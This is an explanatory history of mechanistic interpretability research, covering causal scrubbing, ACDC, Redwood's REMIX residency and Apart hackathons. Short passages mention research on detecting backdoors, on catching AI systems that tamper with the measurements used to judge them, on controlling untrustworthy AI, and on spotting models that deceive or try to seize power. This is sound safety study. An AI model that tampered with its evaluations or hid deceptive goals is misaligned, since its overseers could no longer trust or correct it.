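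The results also varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first set-up. With 100 sentences, the average should still be accurate to within roughly 6 points. The spread suggests that the circuit describes some sentences much better than others, and Variengien suspected that different names trigger different parts of the model. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought based on the faithfulness score, but still probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour.

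### What the scores can establish

A low score is good evidence that an explanation is wrong or incomplete, but a high score doesn't prove it right. The explanation "every part of the model uses every detail of its input" always scores 100 per cent, because it permits no swaps. An explanation can also score well while naming the wrong property, if that property usually occurs with the right one.

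How often they go together depends on the data. In the toy example, the mistaken explanation scores 71 per cent when all 16 strings are equally common. If balanced strings make up half the data, it scores 83 per cent, because the strings that A receives are then less likely to begin with a closing bracket.

Scores also depend on how detailed the explanation is. More detailed claims allow more swaps, so the score usually falls, as it did for the bracket classifier. But when Redwood divided head 2.1's input into pieces and sampled each from a different string, the score rose from 77 to as much as 84 per cent. The researchers thought the improvement was spurious, because some strings carried signs of imbalance that their explanation had missed, and mixing pieces from several strings diluted those signs. They suggested letting an adversary choose among all the swaps an explanation permits, so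 that nobody could raise a score by choosing a convenient way of sampling.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of both the circuit study and causal scrubbing, wrote a few months later that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he could interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95 per cent basically correct, but at 20 or 50 per cent he could not tell whether it was good enough for safety work or "so wrong as to be basically useless". He proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. Redwood later lost confidence in this line of research more generally.

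### Earlier work on causal abstraction

A Stanford group published a closely related method a year and a half before Redwood, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). Their method also expresses an explanation as a small graph and matches its nodes to parts of a network. The paper illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z.

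For the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researcher replaces the activation at that location with its value from the input (4, 5, 6), where it should represent 9. If the hypothesis is right, the network will now output 9 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the location that stores z, the small graph is a "causal abstraction" of the network.

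Causal scrubbing would test the same claim with swaps that should not change the output. It might take the activation from (0, 3, 8), where the first two numbers also add up to 3, and check that the output is still 6. The Stanford method tests whether the output changes in the specific ways the explanation predicts, while causal scrubbing tests whether the model performs as well after swaps that should make no difference if the explanation is right.

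Geiger and colleagues then studied two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One, based on Google's BERT, was 88 per cent accurate on a difficult test set, and its internal activations partly matched the logical structure that the researchers had used to label the examples. The other was 46 per cent accurate and showed no such structure.

When a critic asked whether Redwood had duplicated this work, its researchers replied that they knew it well and considered their method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, found that each approach accepts some explanations that another rejects. Copying components makes causal scrubbing stricter, because it can mix more inputs in a single run. But it is more lenient about errors on individual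 inputs, which can cancel out because it compares average performance. The Stanford method checks the output for each input separately.

Garriga-Alonso had also helped to develop causal scrubbing, so the comparison came partly from an insider. The Stanford group has since incorporated Redwood's techniques into its own theory. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats path patching and causal scrubbing as applications of interchange interventions.

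Both methods require researchers to come up with an explanation first. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, since a researcher who tests the wrong hypotheses may miss a real structure.

### Automating the search for circuits

Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the indirect object study at Redwood, tried to automate some of the search for circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm called ACDC. The paper lists Conmy as independent. His co-authors include Heimersheim, who had found the docstring circuit with Janiak. The team did part of the work at Redwood, with support from its residency.

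"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" divides a typical circuit study into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with example prompts and a way to score it. They then decide how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLP layers. Finally, they repeatedly patch connections to find which ones matter, which is the only step that the paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates.

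ACDC starts with every connection in place and works backward from the output to the input. At each component, it replaces the activation on one incoming connection at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how much the replacement increases the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. If the increase is below a threshold chosen by the researcher, ACDC permanently removes the connection from the circuit. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, it would remove a connection if doing so raised the divergence from 0.200 to 0.204, but keep one whose removal raised it to 0.250.

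ACDC's best result came from a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

Other results depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny artificial models, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On the indirect object task, it missed the negative name movers when it used logit difference as its metric, since removing them increases that difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. In one case, the result also depended on the order in which it tested the connections.

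Conmy and colleagues had to judge ACDC against circuits that people had found, such as the published indirect object circuit, with its 1,041 connections. They warned that these circuits probably included irrelevant connections and left out important ones. A researcher still has to work out what the components ACDC keeps do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it says ACDC rediscovered complete circuits, including the indirect object circuit, without human intervention.

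Researchers are now also trying to automate the interpretation, using language models as agents. The indirect object circuit is a poor test of these agents because it is so well known that an agent that seems to rediscover it may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and refers to the published study, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

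## Redwood's residency and its withdrawal from interpretability

In October 2022, shortly before publishing causal scrubbing, Redwood Research invited applications for REMIX, the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment. Redwood planned to bring 30 to 50 people to Berkeley that winter, for at least a month each, to work in parallel on explaining many language model behaviours. It later described this as the programme's first run, but within months Redwood's leaders had given up on the kind of research that REMIX was meant to expand.

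### The plan for REMIX

Redwood offered to pay for participants' housing, travel and time. Applicants took programming tests and an interview. They needed basic Python and linear algebra but no experience in interpretability. Redwood was especially interested in people who had run experiments in other fields, such as biology or economics. Applicants did not need a research plan either, because Redwood expected its own staff to direct the work by default.

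In the first week, participants would work in pairs through a set curriculum:

| Day | Exercise |
|---|---|
| Monday | Use Redwood's software to read and change activations |
| Tuesday | Reproduce results about induction heads in a small language model |
| Wednesday | Investigate the same heads with causal scrubbing |
| Thursday | Reproduce some of the scrubbing results on the bracket classifier |
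| Friday | Reproduce some of the indirect object results |

After that, small groups would investigate new behaviours, probably in GPT-2 Small, and criticise each other's findings. They could explore with any technique, but had to apply causal scrubbing to every serious result before submitting it for internal review. Redwood thought this rule made a large programme feasible, because it would have expected research by so many newcomers to be unreliable without a common standard of evidence. Causal scrubbing could not confirm an explanation, but Redwood expected it to make reviewing much faster.

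Redwood hoped to learn whether its findings about indirect objects applied to other tasks and models, and to collect enough worked examples to help automate such studies. It also wanted to find people to hire and to practise running a large collaborative project, in case AI safety needed one. Shlegeris expected the research to be worthwhile, but he admitted that there were strong reasons for doubt and that the decision to run the residency rested partly on the value of training people.

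Redwood does not seem to have published a final headcount. Critics wrote the following spring that it had brought in 30 to 50 junior people, but that figure only repeats the planned range. Two papers clearly came out of the programme. One presents ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically. Conmy and colleagues built a prototype during REMIX and wrote that they could not have done the work without the programme's support. The other explains how GPT-2 Small compares two numbers.

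### How GPT-2 compares years

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Ollie Liu of the University of Southern California did the work as part of REMIX, and Variengien, then an intern at Redwood, supervised it.

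They scored the model by adding up the probabilities it gave to years after the start year and subtracting the probabilities it gave to the other years. The score averaged 81.7 per cent over 10,000 sentences. A model that always answered "99" would score 100 per cent, so they also checked that the answer depended on the start year. On average, the model gave the year just after the start year 6 percentage points more probability than the year just before it.

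Hanna and colleagues made the corrupted sentences by changing the last two digits of the start year to "01". A component that receives "1701" should favour any year after 1701, including years such as 1715 that are wrong for a war that began in 1732. They used path patching to feed the corrupted sentence to one component at a time, working backwards from the output as in the indirect object study.

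MLP layers 8 to 11 made the largest direct contributions. MLP layers cannot access earlier positions, so attention heads had to supply the start year. Hanna and colleagues found seven heads in layers 5 to 9 that do this by attending to "32" and writing it into the residual stream at the end of the sentence. When the researchers passed the heads' outputs through the unembedding, "32" was the most favoured token.

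The MLP layers turn this into a preference for larger numbers. The outputs of layers 9 and 10 favour exactly the years above 32, and layer 11 favours roughly the next 50 years. Layer 8 shows no such pattern and mostly affects the answer through the later layers. Hanna and colleagues separated these routes by corrupting them one at a time:

| MLP layer | Drop from corrupting its direct path to the output | Drop from corrupting its paths through later MLP layers |
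|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

To test the whole circuit, the researchers fed the real sentence through the circuit's paths and the corrupted one through all the others. The model scored 72.7 per cent, about 89 per cent of its original score. When they swapped the two inputs, the score was −36.6 per cent, meaning the model gave wrong years a higher probability than right ones. This is good evidence that they found the parts that matter, but weaker evidence of how those parts work, because the test does not check what each layer computes.

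Hanna and colleagues looked for that computation among the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10. Most had almost no effect on the task. No single neuron can do the comparison, because each raises or lowers a fixed pattern of years, and its activation sets only how strongly. A neuron that favours years after 50, for example, would help with a war that began in 1750, but for a war that began in 1732, other neurons would have to favour the years 33 to 50. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of the right pattern, and adding more made it sharper.

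Hanna and colleagues also found that the inputs to the MLP layers are arranged in order of start year. This order could be a natural basis for comparing years, but GPT-2 may not use it, because removing the directions that carried it hardly changed the model's performance. In the modular addition network, by contrast, removing the ten wave directions had left the model worse than guessing. Hanna and colleagues said they could not conclusively explain how the layers compare years.

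The circuit also worked on some other prompts. It recovered 98.8 per cent of performance when the sentence said that something "started in" one year and "ended in" another, and 88.9 per cent when the numbers were prices. On a rising list of years it recovered 67.8 per cent, but this rose to 90.3 per cent when the researchers added another MLP layer and two heads.

GPT-2 uses the same circuit when given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", and predicts a later year when it should predict an earlier one. When given "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, it uses other components and repeats "32". Hanna and colleagues placed the mechanism somewhere between memorised facts and a general understanding of numbers. A test that only counted correct answers on the original task would have missed these failures.

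### Choosing between "is" and "was"

Hanna and colleagues had to design a task simple enough for GPT-2 Small. Shlegeris had already warned about "streetlight interpretability" in the REMIX announcement, and the same warning appears in the indirect object study. He suspected that models get most of their performance from "huge piles of correlations and heuristics" and that tasks with a simple underlying rule were exceptions. He still wanted more such studies, although he could imagine them becoming less useful after about ten.

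His evidence was a preliminary study of how a model chooses between "is" and "was". Ryan Greenblatt, a senior researcher at Redwood, never published the study, but he described it in 2025 on *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, where he and Shlegeris discussed the organisation's history. Greenblatt had picked this choice because it accounts for a relatively large part of a language model's loss, regardless of whether it looked easy to explain.

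He studied small models, with two to four layers, and rewrote each one as a sum of terms. First-order terms give the effect of each earlier word by itself, second-order terms give the extra effect of pairs, and so on. With invented numbers, "yesterday" might raise the score of "was" by 2, and "ago" might also raise it by 2. If the two words carry much the same information, the term for the pair might take 1 back:

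2 + 2 − 1 = 3

Greenblatt plotted these terms and read a great deal of web text to work out what they represented. He found a great many small rules, such as paying slightly more attention to a word if it had a capital letter, and further terms that corrected the first ones. He could list some of the rules but found no simple way to write them all down, and the only obvious way to reproduce the model's choices was to train another model.

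Since the study is unpublished, nobody outside Redwood can check it, and by 2025 Greenblatt had forgotten many of the details. The 2022 announcement already mentioned "a huge number of small effects", so his account of the result is not just hindsight. The method may also have made the models look messier than they are. The computation needed for higher-order terms grew quickly, and Greenblatt now doubts that these terms match the way models work. He got furthest with models built to make the terms easier to separate.

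He also concluded that researchers who publish a circuit may describe one of the ways a model reaches an answer as *the* way, without asking how much of the total effect it explains. If strengthening a component changes the answer as they predicted, they have found one mechanism, but there could be many others, some of them more important.

### Why Redwood stopped

Redwood had taken up interpretability in late 2021, after Anthropic's researchers shared the unpublished work that became their framework for transformers. Shlegeris thought the subject suited him because he was good at mathematics and at inventing concepts. He now says other skills mattered more. The research also made little use of what he considers Redwood's main strength, thinking about what to do when an AI company is in a hurry and safety researchers have few resources.

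Causal scrubbing then gave low scores to explanations that Redwood's researchers had believed. During REMIX's week-long holiday in December 2022, Shlegeris spent time alone in the classroom where he had been giving talks, asking himself whether this research deserved so much effort, and became steadily more doubtful. Greenblatt remembers Redwood as much more pessimistic even before the programme began. He felt that the published literature had led Redwood's researchers to expect a deeper understanding than the field had, though he allowed that they might not have read it carefully enough.

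Redwood's researchers then asked which safety problems required looking inside a model. Even for those problems, the best first project often did not involve explaining the model in terms a person could follow. In the first half of 2023, Redwood tried to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Its researchers started with elaborate methods, some based on causal scrubbing, and were slow to notice that simple ones did better. Simple methods also did better in a project on catching AI systems that tamper with the measurements used to judge them. Later that year, Redwood turned to ways of limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI system could do.

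By 2025, Shlegeris had concluded that "what we should have done is not do interpretability, basically". Greenblatt called that "pretty reasonable", though he was less certain what Redwood should have done instead. But elsewhere in the conversation, they were less negative. Shlegeris said that if Redwood was going to study models' internals, it should have worked like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things and reporting what they saw. He thought the indirect object study had helped the field, if only by showing that circuits would be less tidy than people hoped. Greenblatt wondered whether Redwood had since become too cautious about ambitious research.

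### Redwood's own problems

Part of this history is specific to Redwood as a young organisation. Greenblatt said many of its mistakes happened because the team were not very good researchers at the time and had poor instincts about when to give something up. They had also put a lot of work into software for difficult calculations when an easier experiment might have been enough. A better-run team could have avoided these errors and still studied circuits.

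Anonymous critics made a related case at the end of March 2023, saying that Redwood had received about $21 million, nearly all from Open Philanthropy, and had too little to show for it. About two thirds was for Redwood's own operations and research, and the rest paid for an office it ran for several organisations. The critics also thought Redwood needed more senior machine learning researchers and had expanded projects before knowing whether they would work.

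The critics cited REMIX as one example. They had heard that many of its projects failed for lack of experienced supervision, and they asked why Redwood had trained dozens of people in a line of research it planned to drop within six months. They rated the indirect object paper no higher than the modular addition paper, which had come mainly from two independent researchers. They were also uneasy that one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board.

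Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, agreed that the organisation was producing too little research and put much of the blame on its structure and management. Nanda, whose own paper the critics had praised, called the comparison "somewhat unfair" and thought that causal scrubbing was probably as valuable as the indirect object study. Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood, argued that the critics' method would make any ambitious programme look bad in its early years. He also rated Shlegeris as highly as a research scientist at a top university, and some of the critics revised their opinion of Shlegeris as a result. One reader responded to the criticism of the board seat by saying that funders often sit on the boards of organisations they support and that this is usually considered responsible.

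The best evidence in REMIX's favour comes from a member of ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, who replied that Redwood's training programmes and applicants had been the group's largest single source of recruits. They had supplied three employees and two people on trial. But REMIX was only one of those programmes, and most of these recruits may have come through Redwood's earlier bootcamps in general machine learning.

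### How much must an explanation cover?

Better management would not have simplified the "is" or "was" mechanism or settled how complete an explanation has to be before anyone can rely on it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued about the latter question with Nanda in December 2023, in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda, Shlegeris and Habryka, 2023), a written dialogue moderated by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong.

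Greenblatt thought an explanation of a large model might have to account for about 99 per cent of its performance.

1. Researchers can score an explanation by replacing the model, or part of it, with what the explanation predicts. The score is 0 per cent if the result does no better than a crude guess based on word frequencies, and 100 per cent if it matches the full model.
2. Weak models already score highly on this scale. Much of the improvement over crude guessing comes from such things as basic grammar, so GPT-2 Small is most of the way to GPT-4.
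3. The difference between two strong models is therefore small. By Greenblatt's rough calculation, an explanation of GPT-4 that scored below 98 per cent would perform no better than GPT-3.5.
4. The abilities that worry safety researchers are ones that the strongest models have and weaker models lack.
5. An explanation that scores 90 per cent might therefore cover only harmless abilities and leave out all the dangerous ones.

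Some invented losses show how this works. Suppose crude guessing has a loss of 7.0, the weaker model 2.1 and the stronger model 2.0. The weaker model's score is

(7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 4.9/5.0 = 98 per cent

An explanation of the stronger model that scores 90 per cent has a loss of 7.0 − 0.9 × 5.0 = 2.5. It predicts text less well than the weaker model, so a high score does not guarantee that the explanation covers anything only the stronger model can do.

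Nanda called the point about GPT-3.5 "compelling" but did not accept the conclusion. He doubted that GPT-4 was slightly better everywhere. He thought most of the difference relevant to safety came from a few places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails, and cited research on much smaller models that had found a similar pattern. If he is right, researchers could concentrate on those places without having to explain 99 per cent of everything.

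The Redwood side proposed a test in which Nanda's students would choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one, and look for an explanation that closes 80 per cent of the gap. They expected Nanda to fail, and Greenblatt thought the test would be much harder than anything the field had done. Nanda found the question interesting but was not very optimistic either, partly because the factual knowledge needed for difficult questions is probably spread across many layers. His answer to the 99 per cent argument therefore depended on a kind of result that nobody had yet produced.

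His second objection was that the measurement replaces activations, which puts a model into states it would not normally reach. If one head usually cancels part of another's output, replacing only one of them can hurt performance even when the explanation is correct. A low score might therefore be partly due to the test. His opponents saw no reason to assume this when the explanation might be wrong in some important way. Nanda was open to retraining the rest of the model to fit the explanation, which might separate the two causes but would have its own problems.

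They also disagreed about how much the field's successes showed. Nanda pointed to induction heads as proof that models are not complete chaos. One Redwood participant replied that "they do induction" might be less than 1 per cent of an explanation of those heads. When Nanda asked how much performance would survive if ordinary code for induction replaced the heads, the estimate rose to between 10 and 20 per cent. Nanda's best example of a well-explained head, from his MATS students' work on copy suppression, scored 77 per cent, or 30 to 40 per cent under a more specific explanation. He took such scores as evidence of real structure, but Greenblatt and Shlegeris asked why 50 per cent should count as progress if the target was 99.

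The argument is strongest against using interpretability to certify that a model is not secretly planning to deceive people. Nanda largely agreed, and said that ruling out deception by listing everything a model represents might require an explanation that is 99.9 per cent complete. The Redwood side doubted that even a complete explanation would be enough, because a huge program made of understandable parts can still behave in unforeseen ways when the parts interact. Catching a deceptive model requires much less understanding, because an input that made the model try to seize power would be strong evidence against it even if researchers understood little else about the model. Most practical uses also require much less, but Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted interpretability compared fairly with simpler methods for these uses, such as questioning the model or training a small classifier on its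 activations.

By the end they had not resolved their disagreement or even settled what it was about, but they agreed on some experiments worth trying. One was to explain why a chat model refuses certain requests well enough to write innocent-looking prompts that it would also refuse. Within days, Andy Arditi posted first experiments on refusal in a Llama 2 chat model. Nanda stayed in the field. Two years later he too had become pessimistic about ambitious reverse engineering, although he had not been through Redwood's troubles.

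## Weekend hackathons

Apart Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, ran hackathons that let newcomers try interpretability research in a weekend, while Redwood's residency required at least a month in Berkeley. Apart's Esben Kran hosted its first interpretability hackathon with Nanda in late 2022. Teams had about 48 hours to choose a question, run experiments and write up what they found.

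### How the first event worked

Participants worked online or at sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. Apart gave them starter code, and Nanda opened the event with a 90-minute talk on using an early version of TransformerLens to study transformers.

Apart's organisers came to prefer weekend events to shorter or longer ones. In their experience, people given three weeks often spent much less time on a project than people given two days, and one-day events were good only for brainstorming. Some teams with no working code on Sunday morning still won the top prize.

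About 70 of the 147 people who signed up submitted a total of 25 entries. They rated each other's projects on five criteria. Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon*, the event's page on a site for game-making contests, lists 217 ratings, or about nine per entry. Nanda and Kran then chose the winners, who shared $2,200. Nanda also commented on the winning entries, and this feedback may have been worth more than the money because few people could then give expert feedback.

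In a survey of 28 people after the event, the average stated chance of working on interpretability rose from 52.5 to 60 per cent. That is reasonable evidence that these people enjoyed the weekend and were not put off. It says little about the other participants, who may have been less keen to answer. If all 28 had submitted entries and the other 42 or so submitters had not changed their minds, the average rise would have been

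7.5 × 28/70 = 3 percentage points

There was no comparison group, and the chances people stated just after an exciting weekend don't tell us whether they later made a career of the work. The average also doesn't show how many people became less interested. Finding out in two days that the work doesn't suit them is useful to someone deciding whether to leave a job, but it would lower Apart's figure.

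### The "an" neuron

The second interpretability hackathon, in January 2023, had 11 sites but only 15 entries. Joseph Miller and Clement Neo won a prize for studying how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an", which depends on a word the model has not yet written. LessWrong's index of posts about Apart Research lists their write-up, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, with a karma score (a sum of weighted votes) of 143, compared with 81 for the results of the first hackathon.

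Miller and Neo struggled to find a prompt that made GPT-2 Small predict "an", so they switched to GPT-2 Large. Their prompt described climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, then continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64 per cent. Without the sentence about the pear, its top prediction was "up".

They narrowed down the search in three steps.

1. They used the logit lens to compare "an" with "a" after each layer. The logit difference jumped after the MLP in layer 31.
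2. They changed "apple" to "lemon", so that the model would answer "a", and patched in activations from the apple prompt one layer at a time. Among the MLPs, layers 0 and 31 stood out. The first MLP matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so they concentrated on layer 31.
3. They patched the neurons in layer 31 one at a time. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50 per cent of the logit difference between the two prompts, while the whole MLP layer recovered 49 per cent.

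The other neurons in the layer therefore added nothing overall, although some may have helped while others did harm.

These results all came from one pair of prompts, so Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. They grouped the neuron's activations into narrow bands and counted how often "an" was the model's top prediction in each. The share rose with the activation, and in the highest bands "an" was almost always the top prediction. They also found that "an" occurred 12,000 times in the text but was the top prediction only 1,500 times, which explained why prompts had been so hard to find.

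The weights supported the same conclusion. When a neuron activates, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. The dot product of that vector with a token's unembedding gives the neuron's direct effect on the token's logit. Miller and Neo called this dot product "congruence". Neuron 892 had a higher congruence with "an" than with any other token, and no other neuron had a higher congruence with "an".

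They then searched for other neurons of this kind. A neuron that seemed to predict "though" also predicted "however", so its activation was a poor guide to either word. A stricter search required the neuron and the token to be each other's best match by a wide margin. In the top five pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the model's predictions.

Miller and Neo said they did not know whether congruence measures how much a neuron contributes to a prediction. Attention heads or several weaker neurons might predict the same token, and later layers might cancel a neuron's output. One reader pointed out that doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights would change little in what the model computes, so the size of the output weights can be misleading. Miller and Neo agreed that they should perhaps have considered the input weights.

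The same reader asked why patching layer 31 recovered only half of the difference when the logit lens made that layer look responsible for nearly all of it. Miller and Neo were unsure, but suggested that a later layer might still be adding to "a" because of the lemon. Another reader suspected that they had tried many simple tasks and reported the one that worked. Miller and Neo replied that it was the first thing they had looked at.

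They had also not answered their original question. The neuron boosts "an", but an earlier part of the model has to predict that the word after "an" will probably begin with a vowel. They looked briefly at the neuron's inputs and found no single layer responsible. Nanda, who judged the event, was surprised that patching single neurons worked at all, and found those results much more convincing than the rest.

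Two other January winners made claims that looked stronger than they were. Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer used ACDC to find a circuit for choosing "he" or "she". The circuit kept 65 per cent of the model's performance with 5 per cent of the combinations of head and token position. Nanda thought the 5 per cent figure made the result look better than it was, because most positions don't matter to the task anyway. Michelle Lo had GPT-3 describe what neurons respond to. Nanda looked up one neuron and found that it responded to the "1" in "Page: 1" in one document format, which was far more specific than the description.

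### From shortened examples to neuron graphs

The example texts on Neuroscope are long and often leave it unclear what a neuron is responding to. Alex Foote's entry in the first hackathon was a program that removed words from a text until it had the shortest passage that still activated the neuron. It then used BERT to swap in likely alternatives for each remaining word and checked whether the neuron still responded.

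One neuron in an eight-layer toy model responded to a snippet of code that links to a figure in a scientific article. Its activation was 2.90 on the snippet and stayed the same when some characters changed. It fell to 0.04 without the opening punctuation and to 0.02 when "thumb" replaced the figure's file name.

Nanda loved the idea but said that removing or replacing words after the point where the neuron responds was "totally meaningless", because later words cannot affect earlier activations in a GPT-style model. Nanda offered to help turn the rest into a usable tool and became a co-author.

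*N2G*, short for Neuron to Graph (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), describes a method that first discards everything after the token with the highest activation. The example below shows the remaining steps, using invented numbers for a neuron that responds to "except".

1. In the full text, the neuron's activation at "except" is 4.0. On "except" alone it is 0.5, so the program adds earlier words back one at a time. With "everyone except" it reaches 2.5, more than half of the original, and the program stops.
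2. The program replaces "everyone" with a blank token, and the activation falls back to 0.5. The importance of "everyone" is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. The cutoff is 0.75, so the word counts as necessary context.
3. BERT suggests alternatives, such as "anyone" or "nothing", and the program tests them on the neuron.
4. The program merges the results from many texts into a graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the context each one needs.

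Such a graph makes predictions about new text, so researchers can check it. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built one for every MLP neuron in a six-layer model. They built each graph from half of the 20 texts that most activated the neuron and tested it on the other half. Their F1 score combines the share of the neuron's strong activations that the graph predicted and the share of its predictions that were right. A perfect score is 1. They compared the graphs with two simple tables, one listing the tokens that had activated the neuron and one listing each of those tokens with the five before it.

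| Layer | Neuron to Graph | Table of tokens | Table with five tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs beat both tables in every layer, but they describe neurons in later layers poorly. Those neurons often respond to abstract topics that many different words can express, while a graph matches exact tokens. The test was also fairly easy, because it used only the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and a model with SoLU neurons, which are meant to be easier to interpret.

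Building the graphs took about 48 hours on one T4, the graphics processor in free Colab, or about nine seconds per neuron for a model with six layers of 3,072 neurons. The graphs are also easy to search. Foote and colleagues looked for neurons with the same token as both trigger and context, and found one that responds to repeated sequences of almost any kind, much as an induction head does. They also found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly identical graphs. OpenAI had meanwhile used GPT-4 to explain neurons in ordinary English. Those explanations are easier to read than the graphs but harder for a program to compare.

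### Edited facts that leak

Another prize in the first hackathon went to Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates, who tested ROME, a method that changes a fact in a language model by slightly adjusting the weights of one MLP layer. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, the team found that just mentioning the museum could make the model say that Barack Obama was from Rome. They called this a "loud fact". The edited model also did not conclude that the Louvre was in Italy.

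The standard test for side effects, part of a dataset called CounterFact, had missed the problem. After an edit to one person's native language, for example, the test uses prompts about other people's native languages. These prompts don't mention the person whose information was edited, so they never trigger the edited fact. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) built a harder version, CounterFact+, by putting the edited statement before each prompt. The model might be given the statement that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then have to complete a sentence about Montesquieu's.

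They scored a model by how often it gave the right answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the results were:

| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning limited to one layer | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT, a successor to ROME | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model's score falls by 0.20 because a prompt containing "English" makes any model more likely to output that word, whatever its weights contain. ROME's score falls by 0.46, so the prompt alone cannot explain the drop. ROME scored 0.04 below the unedited model on CounterFact and 0.30 below it on CounterFact+. Of the three editing methods, MEMIT did best on CounterFact and simple fine-tuning did best on CounterFact+, although fine-tuning works less well when someone rephrases the edited fact.

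These scores compare only two possible answers. An edit could also make the model say "Vatican" too often, which they would miss. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also measured how far the edit had moved the model's whole set of predictions, using KL divergence:

divergence = sum over all tokens of P(token) × log(P(token) / P\*(token))

P is the unedited model's probability and P\* is the edited model's. The divergence was about five times as high on the new prompts as on the old ones for ROME on GPT-J, and about 1.6 times as high for fine-tuning.

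The result is convincing because it held for all three models the researchers tested and the experiment had a proper control. The test is narrower than a general test of side effects because they designed it around a failure they had noticed by hand. Researchers still disagree about how to measure such effects. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) found that only about 33 per cent of the side-effect questions in one widely used dataset had reference answers that matched those of an unedited Llama 3 model. Scoring an edited model against those reference answers partly measures gaps in its knowledge that existed before the edit. The divergence measure avoids this problem by comparing the edited model with the unedited one.

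### Backup backup heads

Lucas Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil studied the backup heads in Redwood's indirect object circuit, which take over when researchers remove the name mover heads. They tried different ways of removing heads and found that similar backups responded each time. When they also removed the backups, other heads took over. Nanda found these "backup backup heads" the most exciting part of the project and wanted to know what makes a backup respond.

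Later researchers studied that question, apparently without drawing on this entry. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined how individual heads behave on ordinary text. Its review of earlier research credits the discovery to Wang and colleagues and mentions two papers from 2023, but not the hackathon.

Researchers are still working on how to find backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ranking GPT-2 Small's heads by the damage from removing each one separately placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head only about 60 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50. Ranking them by how much more they mattered once the name movers were removed raised this to 94 per cent.

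### How many entries led anywhere

At least two of the 25 entries in the first hackathon became papers. Nobody seems to have published a count for the other 23, some of which may have continued under other titles. Those 23 ranged from finding the smallest number in a list to explaining why Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, repeats itself when a recording ends in silence. The work on the "an" neuron became a widely read forum post, and later hackathons produced the solutions to Casper's puzzles and the rough project on number sequences.

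Both papers took much more than a weekend. The prize-winning reports contained the central ideas, but the baselines, controls and large-scale tests came afterwards. Foote and Hoelscher-Obermaier each listed Apart as an affiliation, and each wrote with Kran and Fazl Barez, also of Apart. The backup heads entry had a similarly promising finding but does not appear to have had the same help.

Apart Research has since formalized this follow-up. The best teams can go on to its Studio, which lasts four to six weeks, and then to a fellowship of four to six months. In a November 2025 appeal for donations, Apart said the Studio cost about $1,000 per person and the fellowship about $5,000. A hackathon for more than 300 people cost about $12,500, or roughly $40 per person.

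Its totals cover every subject, not just interpretability, and they vary between pages.

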